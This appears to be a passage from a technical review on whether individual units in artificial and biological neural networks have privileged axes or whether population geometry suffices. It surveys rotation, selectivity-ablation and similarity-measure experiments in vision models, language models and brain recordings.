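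Nick Cammarata goes further in the essay *Neural networks are already clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in 2026. According to de Varda and colleagues, he argues that researchers should study neurons and circuits directly because they are already interpretable. De Varda and colleagues see their own results as complementary support for studying native units, but not for the idea that each unit has one meaning. Elhage and colleagues had reported that units in large language models seem rarely to correspond to one clean feature, and a small circuit for one task doesn't overturn that finding.

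The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to MLPs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and attention. This is consistent with the fact that activation functions act on the hidden units of MLPs and not directly on the residual stream.

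## Does the choice of axes affect what a network can do?

A unit can be easy to interpret and still make little difference to what a network does. Researchers have tested the causal claims that a network would perform worse with other axes and that particular units matter, especially those that respond selectively to one kind of input. These two claims need different experiments, because a network could depend heavily on its axes without depending on any single unit if many units contribute to the same computation.

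### Rotating a layer and retraining the rest

Brown and colleagues tested whether a vision network can work in arbitrary axes. They trained a small convolutional network called Myrtle-CNN to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then randomly rotated the inputs to the first layer's activation function. They froze the rotated layer and retrained all the later layers on the same images. They then repeated this procedure for each subsequent layer in turn.

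The later layers could not fully undo the rotations. Accuracy fell significantly instead of returning to about 92%, and it fell further as more layers were frozen. The drop was about as large as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing just one layer also increased the error, especially when that layer was deep in the network.

As in the bars example, the activation function applied after a rotation discards information that the later layers depend on. Rotating the first few layers harmed performance less, but this is weak evidence that their axes are arbitrary, because earlier work had found that even random filters can replace the early layers of a vision network with little loss in performance.

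A rotation also changes how often each unit is active. Suppose training has set the biases so that each unit is silent for most images. A rotated unit mixes many units with positive and negative weights, so its average input could be well above or below zero, and it might be active for almost every image or almost none. Unsuitable biases may therefore explain some of the damage, and retraining only the biases of the rotated layer would show how much.

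The result also depends on freezing the layer. If the rotated layer could keep learning, its weights would be a new starting point, and training could presumably find good axes again.

The experiment shows that arbitrary axes fail, but it doesn't show that a network needs one particular set. Brown and colleagues conclude that no single set is necessary, because separately trained networks perform equally well even though their units match imperfectly. But those networks also differ in geometry, and each geometry might need its own axes. A stricter test would rotate one network's layer so that its units matched another network's as closely as possible, then freeze that layer and retrain the rest. If accuracy stayed high, the same geometry would work in at least two sets of axes.

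None of this applies to a language model's residual stream, where Elhage and colleagues' rotated models trained as well as ordinary ones.

### Training towards or away from another network's axes

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava and colleagues manipulated the axes during training instead of afterwards. They trained 100 AlexNets and 80 Myrtle-CNNs on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs each. An extra term in the training objective rewarded either a high or a low soft matching score with the corresponding layer of a reference network. The reported statistics imply that, for each layer, ten networks were trained for a high score and ten for a low score.

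For every layer, the networks that matched the reference classified images more accurately than those that avoided it, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that privileged axes improve performance.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the axes, because soft matching also depends on geometry. A network can lower its score by rotating its tuning curves or by discarding information it would otherwise share with the reference. In a deep layer, the reference's units carry a lot of information about the image categories, so a network trained to avoid matching them may lose information it needs for the task. Matching could also help for reasons unrelated to axes, since a network that imitates a trained one gets extra guidance about the images. Both effects should be stronger in deeper layers, so the wider gap there doesn't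 favour an explanation based on axes.

Two more groups of networks would make the result much easier to interpret. Networks trained without the extra term would show whether matching helps or avoidance hurts. Networks trained to match a randomly rotated copy of the reference would get the same geometry and guidance, but along different axes. If they performed worse than networks that matched the original, the axes would be the most likely cause. This matching would have to use responses from before the activation function, because a ReLU layer can't reproduce the negative values in a rotated copy. Training for longer would also help, since a gap after 20 epochs might reflect faster learning rather than higher final accuracy.

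The theorem in *Contravariance Theory* requires shared axes only for networks that also agree linearly, so it doesn't strictly predict that avoiding the reference's axes will reduce accuracy. A network could avoid them without losing accuracy if it solved the task with a different geometry.

### Are selective units more important?

Early work on single units asked whether the units that are easiest to describe are also the ones a network relies on most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied classifiers for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They measured how strongly each unit preferred one class with the index

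selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the unit's average response to its preferred class and b is its average response to all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then set units to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images grew.

A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage silencing it would do. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where the negative relationship came mostly from early layers. In the ImageNet network, silencing selective units did no more damage than silencing unselective ones.

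The index misses some useful kinds of tuning. With ten classes, a unit that responds fully to five and never to the others separates the two groups perfectly, but its index is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues found much the same result with mutual information, which does capture such tuning. They did not measure selectivity for simpler features, such as edges, and they warn that their result might not extend to those features.

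Overall accuracy can also stay almost the same when an ablation damages specific classes. If a network recognises 1,000 classes and an ablation lowers accuracy by 30 points in ten of them, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou and colleagues found that removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy but significantly harmed a subset of classes. Leavitt and Morcos note in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that the harmed classes in that study did not always include the unit's preferred class, and that accuracy on other classes often rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

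*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that some units were important for most classes, some for a few specific classes, and some for none. The distribution of a unit's incoming weights was a better indicator of its importance. This partly answers a question raised in the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) about what predicts importance if selectivity doesn't.

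These studies compare units with each other, so they don't conflict with the rotation experiment. A network could rely equally on selective and unselective units and still fail when its axes are rotated.

### Training without class-selective units

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit, but not whether the network needed to develop such units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added selectivity to the training objective:

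loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α discourages class-selective units, and a positive α encourages them. The average covers every convolutional layer but not the output layer, whose units must be selective because each represents a class.

In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, reduced accuracy by only about 2%. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity significantly reduced accuracy in every network tested.

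A network might satisfy the penalty just by rotating its representation so that class information moves away from the unit axes. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by estimating the highest selectivity that any weighted sums of the units could achieve, and found that the penalty reduced that too. They also compared networks using CCA, which ignores rotations. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate the representation.

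These checks also limit what the experiment can show about axes, because the penalty suppressed class selectivity in all directions, not only along the units. The experiment shows that image classifiers can work without strong class selectivity in their hidden layers, but not that they can work without special axes, because units tuned to edges or textures can have low class selectivity and still be better than rotated ones. Leavitt and Morcos mention a 2018 study by Ukita in which silencing units with strong orientation tuning did more damage than silencing units with weak tuning.

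*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from this work that studying class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring". That now looks too strong, because *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that class selectivity is important for learning during the first epochs. It is not obvious how this fits with the earlier experiment, where the penalty on selectivity usually applied from the start. Perhaps ordinary training relies on selective units early on, but a network can learn in another way when a penalty discourages them.

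In follow-up work described in the same paper, Leavitt and Morcos found that encouraging selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks (small image changes designed to fool a network), while discouraging it made them more resistant to natural disturbances. The best amount of selectivity may therefore depend on which of these the network has to handle.

### Ablations in language models

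More recent studies choose units for a particular ability and then silence many of them together. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did this for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Each phenomenon had 1,000 pairs of sentences, each pairing a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. They used half of the pairs to find the 1% of residual stream units whose activations best separated the two kinds of sentence. They then set those units to zero and used the other half to test whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

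Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 when a random 1% of units were silenced. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 12.72 in Mistral and 20.91 in Gemma. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun, shared many of their top units. As in the older vision studies, reliable tuning was not a good guide to importance, since ablation did not lower accuracy more for phenomena with more consistent sets of units.

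The comparison with random units doesn't show that the axes are special, because the best units would have an advantage over random ones in any set of axes. Suppose a model represents a grammatical distinction along one direction, randomly oriented relative to the units. The 1% of units with the largest components would then carry about 8% of that direction's squared length, while a random 1% would carry about 1%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the native axes and that other axes might reveal structure they missed.

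In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied the hidden MLP units, which do pass through an activation function, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They paired each problem with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, such as "86 + 15" with "86 + 16". They scored each unit by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions by its estimated effect on the answer, and kept the top 0.1% for each task (1,311 to 2,523 units).

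They then tested the top units for one task on another. While the model worked on a problem from the second task, they replaced those units' activations with the ones the units would have had on the altered version. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Source of the altered units | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
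|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

All six models had this pattern, although the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The specialisation was strongest in a small set of units. When Han and colleagues altered the top 5% of units in one Qwen model instead of the top 0.1%, the loss rose to 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains, so the ratio between them dropped from about 9 to 2.6.

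The small losses across domains don't prove that the altered units are unnecessary for those tasks. Swapping activations only has an effect if a unit responds differently to the two versions of a problem. A unit needed for arithmetic whatever the numbers would have nearly the same activation in both, so swapping would not reveal its importance. Han and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment on one model, setting units to zero or to their average activations, and found the same overall pattern.

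These results are stronger evidence of special axes than those from the residual stream. In arbitrary axes, the top 0.1% of units would carry only about 1.3% of a randomly oriented direction, and changing so little would be unlikely to cause a 26-point drop. However, this calculation doesn't apply exactly here, because Han and colleagues' score multiplies two quantities and can therefore favour units with unusually large effects even when the axes are arbitrary.

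### Would separate units reduce interference?

Biologists often explain specialised neurons by saying that silent cells save energy, but nothing in a language model's training penalises active units. Han and colleagues therefore suggest that specialisation prevents interference. Mixed codes might interfere with each other when a model uses several kinds of information at once, and learning about one domain might overwrite what the model has learned about another. This suggestion is untested, as is a similar one by de Varda and colleagues about the residual stream.

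A network can avoid interference without using separate units. Suppose a linear readout learns from an activation pattern f. Plain gradient descent changes the readout's weights by a multiple of f, so its response to another pattern g changes in proportion to f·g. If f and g are orthogonal, the response to g doesn't change, even if both patterns involve every unit in the layer. Separate units have an advantage over orthogonal directions only where something treats the units individually, such as an activation function or the Adam optimiser.

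### What ablation cannot show

Silencing a unit can have little effect even if the unit carries essential information. If three units carry the same signal, the network may work almost normally when one is silenced but fail when all three are. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this redundancy might explain conflicting results. Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed that selectivity did not predict the effect of silencing single units, but when they silenced many units together, selectivity appeared to be beneficial.

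The rest of the network can also compensate for a missing unit, or make the damage worse. Most language models rescale the residual stream before each block, so setting one very large coordinate to zero makes all the others larger in the next block's input. The measured loss combines the unit's own contribution with these side effects.

Ablation can also put a network into a state it never reaches on real inputs. Zero is a normal value for a ReLU unit, but not for a residual stream coordinate that is always near 50. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units in their CIFAR-10 networks to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero, perhaps because a unit that is usually either silent or strongly active rarely takes its average value. The swaps that Han and colleagues used give each unit a value from a real input, although the combination with the other units may still be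 unnatural. A swap also adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one, which helps explain why swaps caused the largest losses.

To find out whether native units are special, one would have to compare them with other directions. Removing a direction u, of length one, from an activation vector h gives

h′ = h − (u·h)u.

Removing the component of a layer's activity along a direction u sets a unit to zero if u is that unit's axis. One could also take directions from a randomly rotated set of axes, select the most relevant ones by the same criterion as the units, remove the same number, and compare the damage with that from removing units.

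Morcos and colleagues silenced units and also perturbed random directions by adding noise to all units at once. Networks that had memorised random labels were more sensitive to both than ordinary networks, so their fragility was not specific to the native axes. But they did not match the noise to the silencing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a unit matters more than a random direction.

Even a matched comparison could be unfair in a ReLU layer. Silencing a unit sets it to zero, a value it often has anyway, but removing a random direction changes every unit slightly and can make some negative, which never normally happens. Removing random directions might do more damage simply because it produces impossible activations. A better comparison would measure how specific the damage is, using the ratio of losses in the same domain to losses in other domains, as Han and colleagues did for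 native units. Impossible activations should harm all domains to some extent, so if the total damage was similar, a higher ratio for native units would be good evidence that they separate abilities better than rotated directions do.

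## Is population geometry enough for the questions researchers ask?

A researcher who wants to know whether a population of neurons distinguishes two odours may not care which neuron responds to what. Those who think geometry is enough hold that most questions about representations are like this one. Their arguments concern decoding, mixed selectivity, drift over time and the right level of description. Each argument has a serious reply, and some of the replies count against geometry as much as against tuning.

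### What a decoder can read

A readout with freely adjustable weights can undo a rotation. If the noise is equally large in all directions and does not depend on the stimulus, geometry determines what an ideal observer can decode. Kriegeskorte and Wei add that, under the same noise conditions, geometry also determines the whole distribution of the observer's errors in estimating a stimulus.

More limited decoders also do equally well after a rotation, if they can read the entire population and apply any affine map. It isn't clear that either condition holds in a brain, where each cell receives input from only a small share of the neurons in another area. Kriegeskorte and Wei acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how the brain reads out its codes.

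Constraining the decoder's weights makes the axes matter only for some kinds of constraint. A rotation doesn't affect a penalty on squared weights, but it can matter if the number of connections or the sign of the weights is limited. Dorrell and colleagues cite evidence that synaptic transmission uses more energy than any other part of spiking, so real readouts probably use a lot of energy, but that doesn't establish which kind of constraint applies.

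A restriction on signs is plausible because long-range connections between cortical areas come mostly from excitatory cells, which can only raise the activity of their targets. In the earlier bars example, a later cell with only excitatory inputs can read "vertical" from the original units. It can't do so from the rotated difference and total units, because a horizontal bar produces the same total signal as a vertical bar and a larger difference signal. With any positive weights, the cell therefore responds at least as strongly to the horizontal bar. A local inhibitory cell could supply the missing negative weight, so the rotated code would still be usable with extra wiring.

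The decoder argument fits artificial networks better because a fully connected layer can give every unit a positive or negative weight, and the usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights.

The assumption about noise also matters. Neurons' spike counts tend to vary more at higher firing rates. Kriegeskorte and Wei suggest taking the square root of every response before measuring distances when the noise is independent across neurons and each count is Poisson, with variance equal to its mean. The square root makes the noise roughly equal in all directions, but it transforms each neuron's response separately, so the resulting distances depend on the axes.

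Suppose the responses in the bars example are ten times larger, and a constant is added to the rotated difference unit to keep its rate from going negative. Before the square root, the horizontal and vertical bars are equally far apart in both codes. After it, they are 4.47 apart in the original code and 3.76 apart in the rotated one, so they are easier to tell apart reliably in the original code. A vertical bar and a blank screen are easier to tell apart in the rotated code, where the distance is 3.76 rather than 3.16. With this kind of noise, two codes related by a rotation can carry different amounts of information about the same distinction.

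### Is mixed tuning random tuning?

Neurons in higher brain areas often respond to combinations of task variables that have no simple description. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term "mixed selectivity" to work by Rigotti and colleagues (2013) on the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in memory and planning. They found that the population's responses had a higher dimension when neurons responded to nonlinear mixtures of conditions than to single conditions or linear mixtures. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of ways a linear classifier can divide the conditions grows exponentially with this dimension.

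The bars example has four stimuli (a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both bars and a blank screen), and there are 16 ways to label each one "yes" or "no". With one unit for each bar, a weighted sum and a threshold can produce 14 of these labelings. The other two separate the stimuli with exactly one bar from those with none or both. Adding a third unit that responds only when both bars are present makes all 16 possible, because the weighted sum can then add the first two units and subtract twice the third. A unit that averages the first two would not help, because it adds no dimension.

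Rotation can change how single neurons are tuned, but it leaves the dimension of the population's geometry unchanged, so tuning can't be inferred from high dimension. For example, a population with one cell for each of the four stimuli, each silent for the other three stimuli, has the same dimension as the three-unit code. Each cell is highly selective, but it still counts as having mixed selectivity because it responds to a nonlinear combination of the two bars. High dimension and mixed selectivity therefore don't show that neurons are arbitrary mixtures, so they aren't enough reason to stop studying neurons one at a time.

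Researchers can separately test whether mixed tuning is also random. One simple model of the prefrontal cortex is a reservoir, a network with fixed random connections among its units. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of a reservoir's 1,000 units had mixed selectivity for the task variables. Real prefrontal neurons are more varied. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that some cells in monkeys were selective for only one variable (a number, its position in a sequence, or the final decision), while others combined these variables. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and because noise can hide weak mixing, so that a real cell appears to respond to only one variable.

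In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) compared models more directly with prefrontal recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two images. Models in which each cell receives fixed random inputs only partly explained the mixed selectivity in these data. A random network reproduced the pattern after rewiring based on Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together. Some of the structure in mixed tuning may therefore come from learning, and a rotation would scramble it.

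The case for relying on geometry alone is stronger in populations without distinct cell types, where neurons mix features with weights that vary continuously from neuron to neuron. If those weights were Gaussian, the cloud of tuning curves would look much the same after a rotation. But a continuum can still have special axes. For example, bell-shaped tuning curves spread evenly around all orientations form a continuum, and a random rotation would turn them into curves with several peaks and troughs.

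### Drift over days

Recordings of the same cells over time show that tuning can change while an animal keeps performing its task equally well. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Behaviour therefore can't depend on every cell keeping its tuning, and geometry is an obvious candidate for what stays constant. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, note that in several models of drift, responses change but the table of dot products remains stable.

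However, stable geometry doesn't explain stable behaviour by itself, because it guarantees only that some suitable readout exists. If a later cell reads horizontal bars from unit 1 and the code then rotates by 45 degrees, that cell will receive the difference signal instead. All the distances are unchanged, but the old readout no longer works. For behaviour to stay stable, the readout must adapt along with the code, or the drift must be confined to directions that the readout ignores.

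Drift of single cells is also compatible with stable axes, because neurons might exchange roles while the population keeps the same set of tuning curves. Such a reordering does not affect soft matching. One could test for it by comparing recordings from two days without using the cells' identities, then repeating the comparison after randomly rotating one recording. If the native axes matched no better than random ones, drift would be much stronger evidence for geometry.

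The geometry isn't always stable either. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth cite cortical recordings in which the similarities between responses changed over time. If a property is irrelevant whenever it changes while behaviour stays the same, then geometry would be irrelevant as well as tuning.

### The level of description

Barack and Krakauer (2021), in *Two views on the cognitive brain*, contrast explanations based on particular neurons and their connections with explanations based on spaces of population activity, and favour the latter for cognition. For example, a population might keep a running total of the evidence for a decision by moving its activity along a line in activation space. The computation depends on the position along the line, and the line is the same whichever axes one uses to describe it.

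This is a good reason to describe what a population computes without mentioning single cells, but it is less convincing as a claim about how the population computes it. Activity stays on the line because each neuron combines its inputs and applies its own threshold. In a rotated population with the same kind of neurons, activity would generally move differently.

A network's function doesn't determine its geometry, since redundant units can change the geometry without changing what the network computes. Dorrell and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Braun and colleagues (2025), which found that linear networks with the same function can have completely unrelated similarity matrices unless further assumptions are made. A suitable penalty on weights or activity makes the similarity matrix unique.

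So anyone who infers function from geometry needs to assume that the system is efficient in some way. Dorrell and colleagues showed that tuning curves are unique too under a similar assumption, if activity is non-negative and the tuning curves differ enough from each other. The case for tuning is therefore closer to the case for geometry than the argument suggests, although it requires stronger assumptions.

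*Representation biases* describes an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Each step is systematic, but the codes have no readable relation to the quantities they represent. Such calculations are usually too slow to be practical, so brains and trained networks are unlikely to work this way. The example shows only that looking at a representation is not guaranteed to reveal the computation.

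### Equivalent codes with different geometry

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that two codes can be equally good for the same purpose and yet have different geometry. Their simplest model has four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Neuron *i* prefers the direction θᵢ, and its response to a stimulus at angle θ is

hᵢ(θ) = max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ)).

The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, so they are φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. The offset φ is arbitrary, like the choice of where to put the first number on a clock with no fixed top. The table gives the four neurons' responses for two offsets:

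| Stimulus | Responses, φ = 0° | Responses, φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

For any offset φ, a linear readout can recover the direction perfectly. Subtracting the third neuron's response from the first's gives the stimulus's coordinate along the first neuron's preferred direction, and subtracting the fourth's from the second's gives the other coordinate. But the dot product between responses to neighbouring stimuli is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 in the first code and 0.5 in the second. Rotations preserve dot products, so no rotation of activation space can turn one code into the other. Linear CKA between the two codes on these four stimuli is 0.82.

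The codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. Suppose the task is to separate 0° and 180° from 90° and 270°. A linear readout can do this in the first code by adding the responses of the first and third neurons. It cannot do this in the second code, because the responses to 0° and 180° have the same sum as the responses to 90° and 270°. The difference in geometry then reflects a difference in what a linear readout can do, so Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call the offset a confound that researchers need to consider, not always a flaw in the measure.

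The effect shrinks quickly if more neurons share the circle and each still responds to half of it. The cosine similarity between responses to stimuli 90 degrees apart can vary by 0.5 with four neurons, about 0.10 with eight and 0.025 with 16. The variation remains large if each neuron's tuning narrows as neurons are added. Training can also leave a large network with few distinct neurons. In one simulation, noisy gradient descent gathered 15 neurons into four directions, which kept drifting, and the similarity matrix drifted with them. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

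To test less artificial data, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small autoencoders on rotated versions of a single image of a handwritten Japanese character. The measured similarity between two rotated images correlated strongly with the absolute value of a network's offset (0.76), but the reconstruction error did not (0.03). CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew. The images still formed a perfect circle of rotations, which made them much more symmetrical than most natural image sets. They also found that similarity matrices in ordinary image classifiers varied with rotation, but they don't claim that the rotated versions are functionally equivalent in those networks.

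Soft matching doesn't solve this problem, because changing the offset shifts every tuning curve. On the four stimuli in the table, its correlation score between the two codes is 0.58, lower than CKA. Symmetry also weakens the case for special axes. If all directions on the circle are equivalent, no direction is the right one for a neuron to prefer. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that it may not make sense to ask whether neurons align with the stimulus's axes. In their simulations, neither non-negative activity nor an energy penalty led to one particular offset.

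### Similar geometry with different organisation

In the opposite case, two populations have matching geometry, but tuning is distributed differently across their neurons. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) study this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* by placing neurons with similar tuning near each other in a cloud, which they call the encoding manifold. Neurons from the mouse retina form separate clusters that correspond to known cell types, while those from the primary visual cortex form a smooth continuum.

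They compare such clouds by Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is related to the optimal transport used in soft matching. It compares the distances between neurons in one system with those in the other, rather than the tuning of matched neurons, so it measures whether the two clouds have the same shape.

For a controlled test, Bertram and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to classify handwritten digits. Half had an extra training objective that pulled units with the same preferred digit towards similar responses. Both groups classified about 98.5% of the digits correctly. The table gives their average similarity to the ordinary networks, over 20 random seeds per group:

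| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes score | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. Yet the clustered networks relied on less overlapping sets of units for different digits, and their units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected to each other. The clustered networks also did slightly worse on heavily blurred digits, with 28.2% correct compared with 31.8%.

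The experiment is good evidence that scores on the usual measures can stay high despite a large change in tuning, although accuracy and the geometric scores both fell when the clustering objective was much stronger. It is weaker evidence that the change in tuning caused the difference on blurred images, since the extra objective could have changed the networks in other ways.

Bertram and colleagues also found that a well-chosen 5% of neurons from the mouse retina or visual cortex could nearly reproduce the full population's scores. Equally small groups from other parts of the cloud reproduced the scores less well, so the researchers reject the explanation that the remaining neurons are redundant. This difference shows that the neurons aren't interchangeable, but each kind could still have many near-duplicates.

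They then compared samples spread across the whole cloud with samples concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. RSA and CKA were close to their maximum for both. Only a classifier that labels each response according to its nearest neighbours did worse on the concentrated samples. On one set of recordings of mice viewing striped patterns, its accuracy fell from 0.80 for the spread-out sample to 0.20 for the concentrated one. Two sets of distances can therefore be almost perfectly correlated even when much of the usable information has been lost, so researchers interested in decoding should measure it directly.

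### Strong signals and important ones

Measures of geometry give more weight to features that cause large differences in activity, which can be misleading. *Representation biases* describes networks trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned both perfectly, and a linear readout of the last hidden layer gave both answers. But the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard answer only about 5%.

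When compared using RSA, a network that had learned both tasks was very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one and very different from those that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard task weren't very similar to each other either. Someone who inferred shared computations from these scores would conclude that the two-task network barely did the hard task.

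Part of the imbalance arises because networks tend to learn easy features first. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks can also compute the hard answer in several ways, which leave different intermediate signals in the hidden layer and spread the variance over many directions.

Unit matching has the same weakness. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those with information about the hard feature usually responded more strongly to the easy one. Soft matching relies on correlations between units, so the easy feature would dominate its score. A measure that ignored variance would have the opposite problem. A network with two outputs can use at most two directions of its last hidden layer, but such a measure would weight all directions equally, including those that contain only noise.

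A linear decoder without a penalty on its weights does better in principle, because it can amplify a weak signal as much as necessary. In practice, noise affects weak signals most, and the penalties that researchers add to cope with noise favour strong signals again. Researchers also have to know which feature to decode.

### Matching measures to questions

These results suggest choosing a measure according to the question, and treating a high score as evidence only for what that measure compares:

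| Question | Suitable measure | What a high score supports | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| What information is available? | A decoder tested on new stimuli | A readout of this kind can recover the feature | That the system itself uses the feature |
| Are the stimuli arranged alike? | RSA, CKA or Procrustes | The strongest distinctions between stimuli agree | That weaker features or single units agree |
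| Do the same units recur? | Soft matching with a rotation test | Native axes agree better than random ones | That the units are interpretable or necessary |
| Are the units grouped alike? | Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | The clouds of tuning curves have similar shapes | That corresponding groups respond to the same stimuli |

For the first question, the decoder should resemble the readout the researcher cares about. An engineer who wants to extract a feature from a network can use every unit and any weights, so the axes don't matter. A neuroscientist who asks what one brain area could learn from another should limit the number and signs of the decoder's connections, and then the axes may affect the answer.

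Rotation-invariant metrics answer the second question well, and that question suits many studies of perception, where the aim is to predict which stimuli people or animals will confuse. A low similarity score needs more careful interpretation, because two systems can differ in geometry and still perform the same task, as in the circle model.

Measuring how information is distributed across units requires a metric that depends on the axes. Soft matching and Gromov–Wasserstein similarity can give different results. If one network had a cluster of units for each digit and another had the same clusters with the digits 3 and 8 exchanged, the two clouds of units could have identical shapes even though many units in one network had no counterpart in the other.

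No similarity score can establish that two systems share a mechanism, because different connections can produce the same responses. Researchers have to intervene on the systems to establish that. They could match units using one set of stimuli, silence the matched units in both systems, and test whether both make the same errors on new tasks. Matching errors would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than any of the scores in the table.

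Even so, *Representation biases* warns that researchers usually choose what to silence with the same tools that favour strong signals, so they may never test the weaker ones. A strong intervention can also make one cause look like the only one by overwhelming other mechanisms that normally contribute. The paper therefore recommends measuring behaviour as completely as possible, under varied conditions, and then looking for behaviour that the known features don't explain. In the digit experiment, for instance, accuracy on blurred images differed between groups of networks that RSA and CKA could not tell apart.
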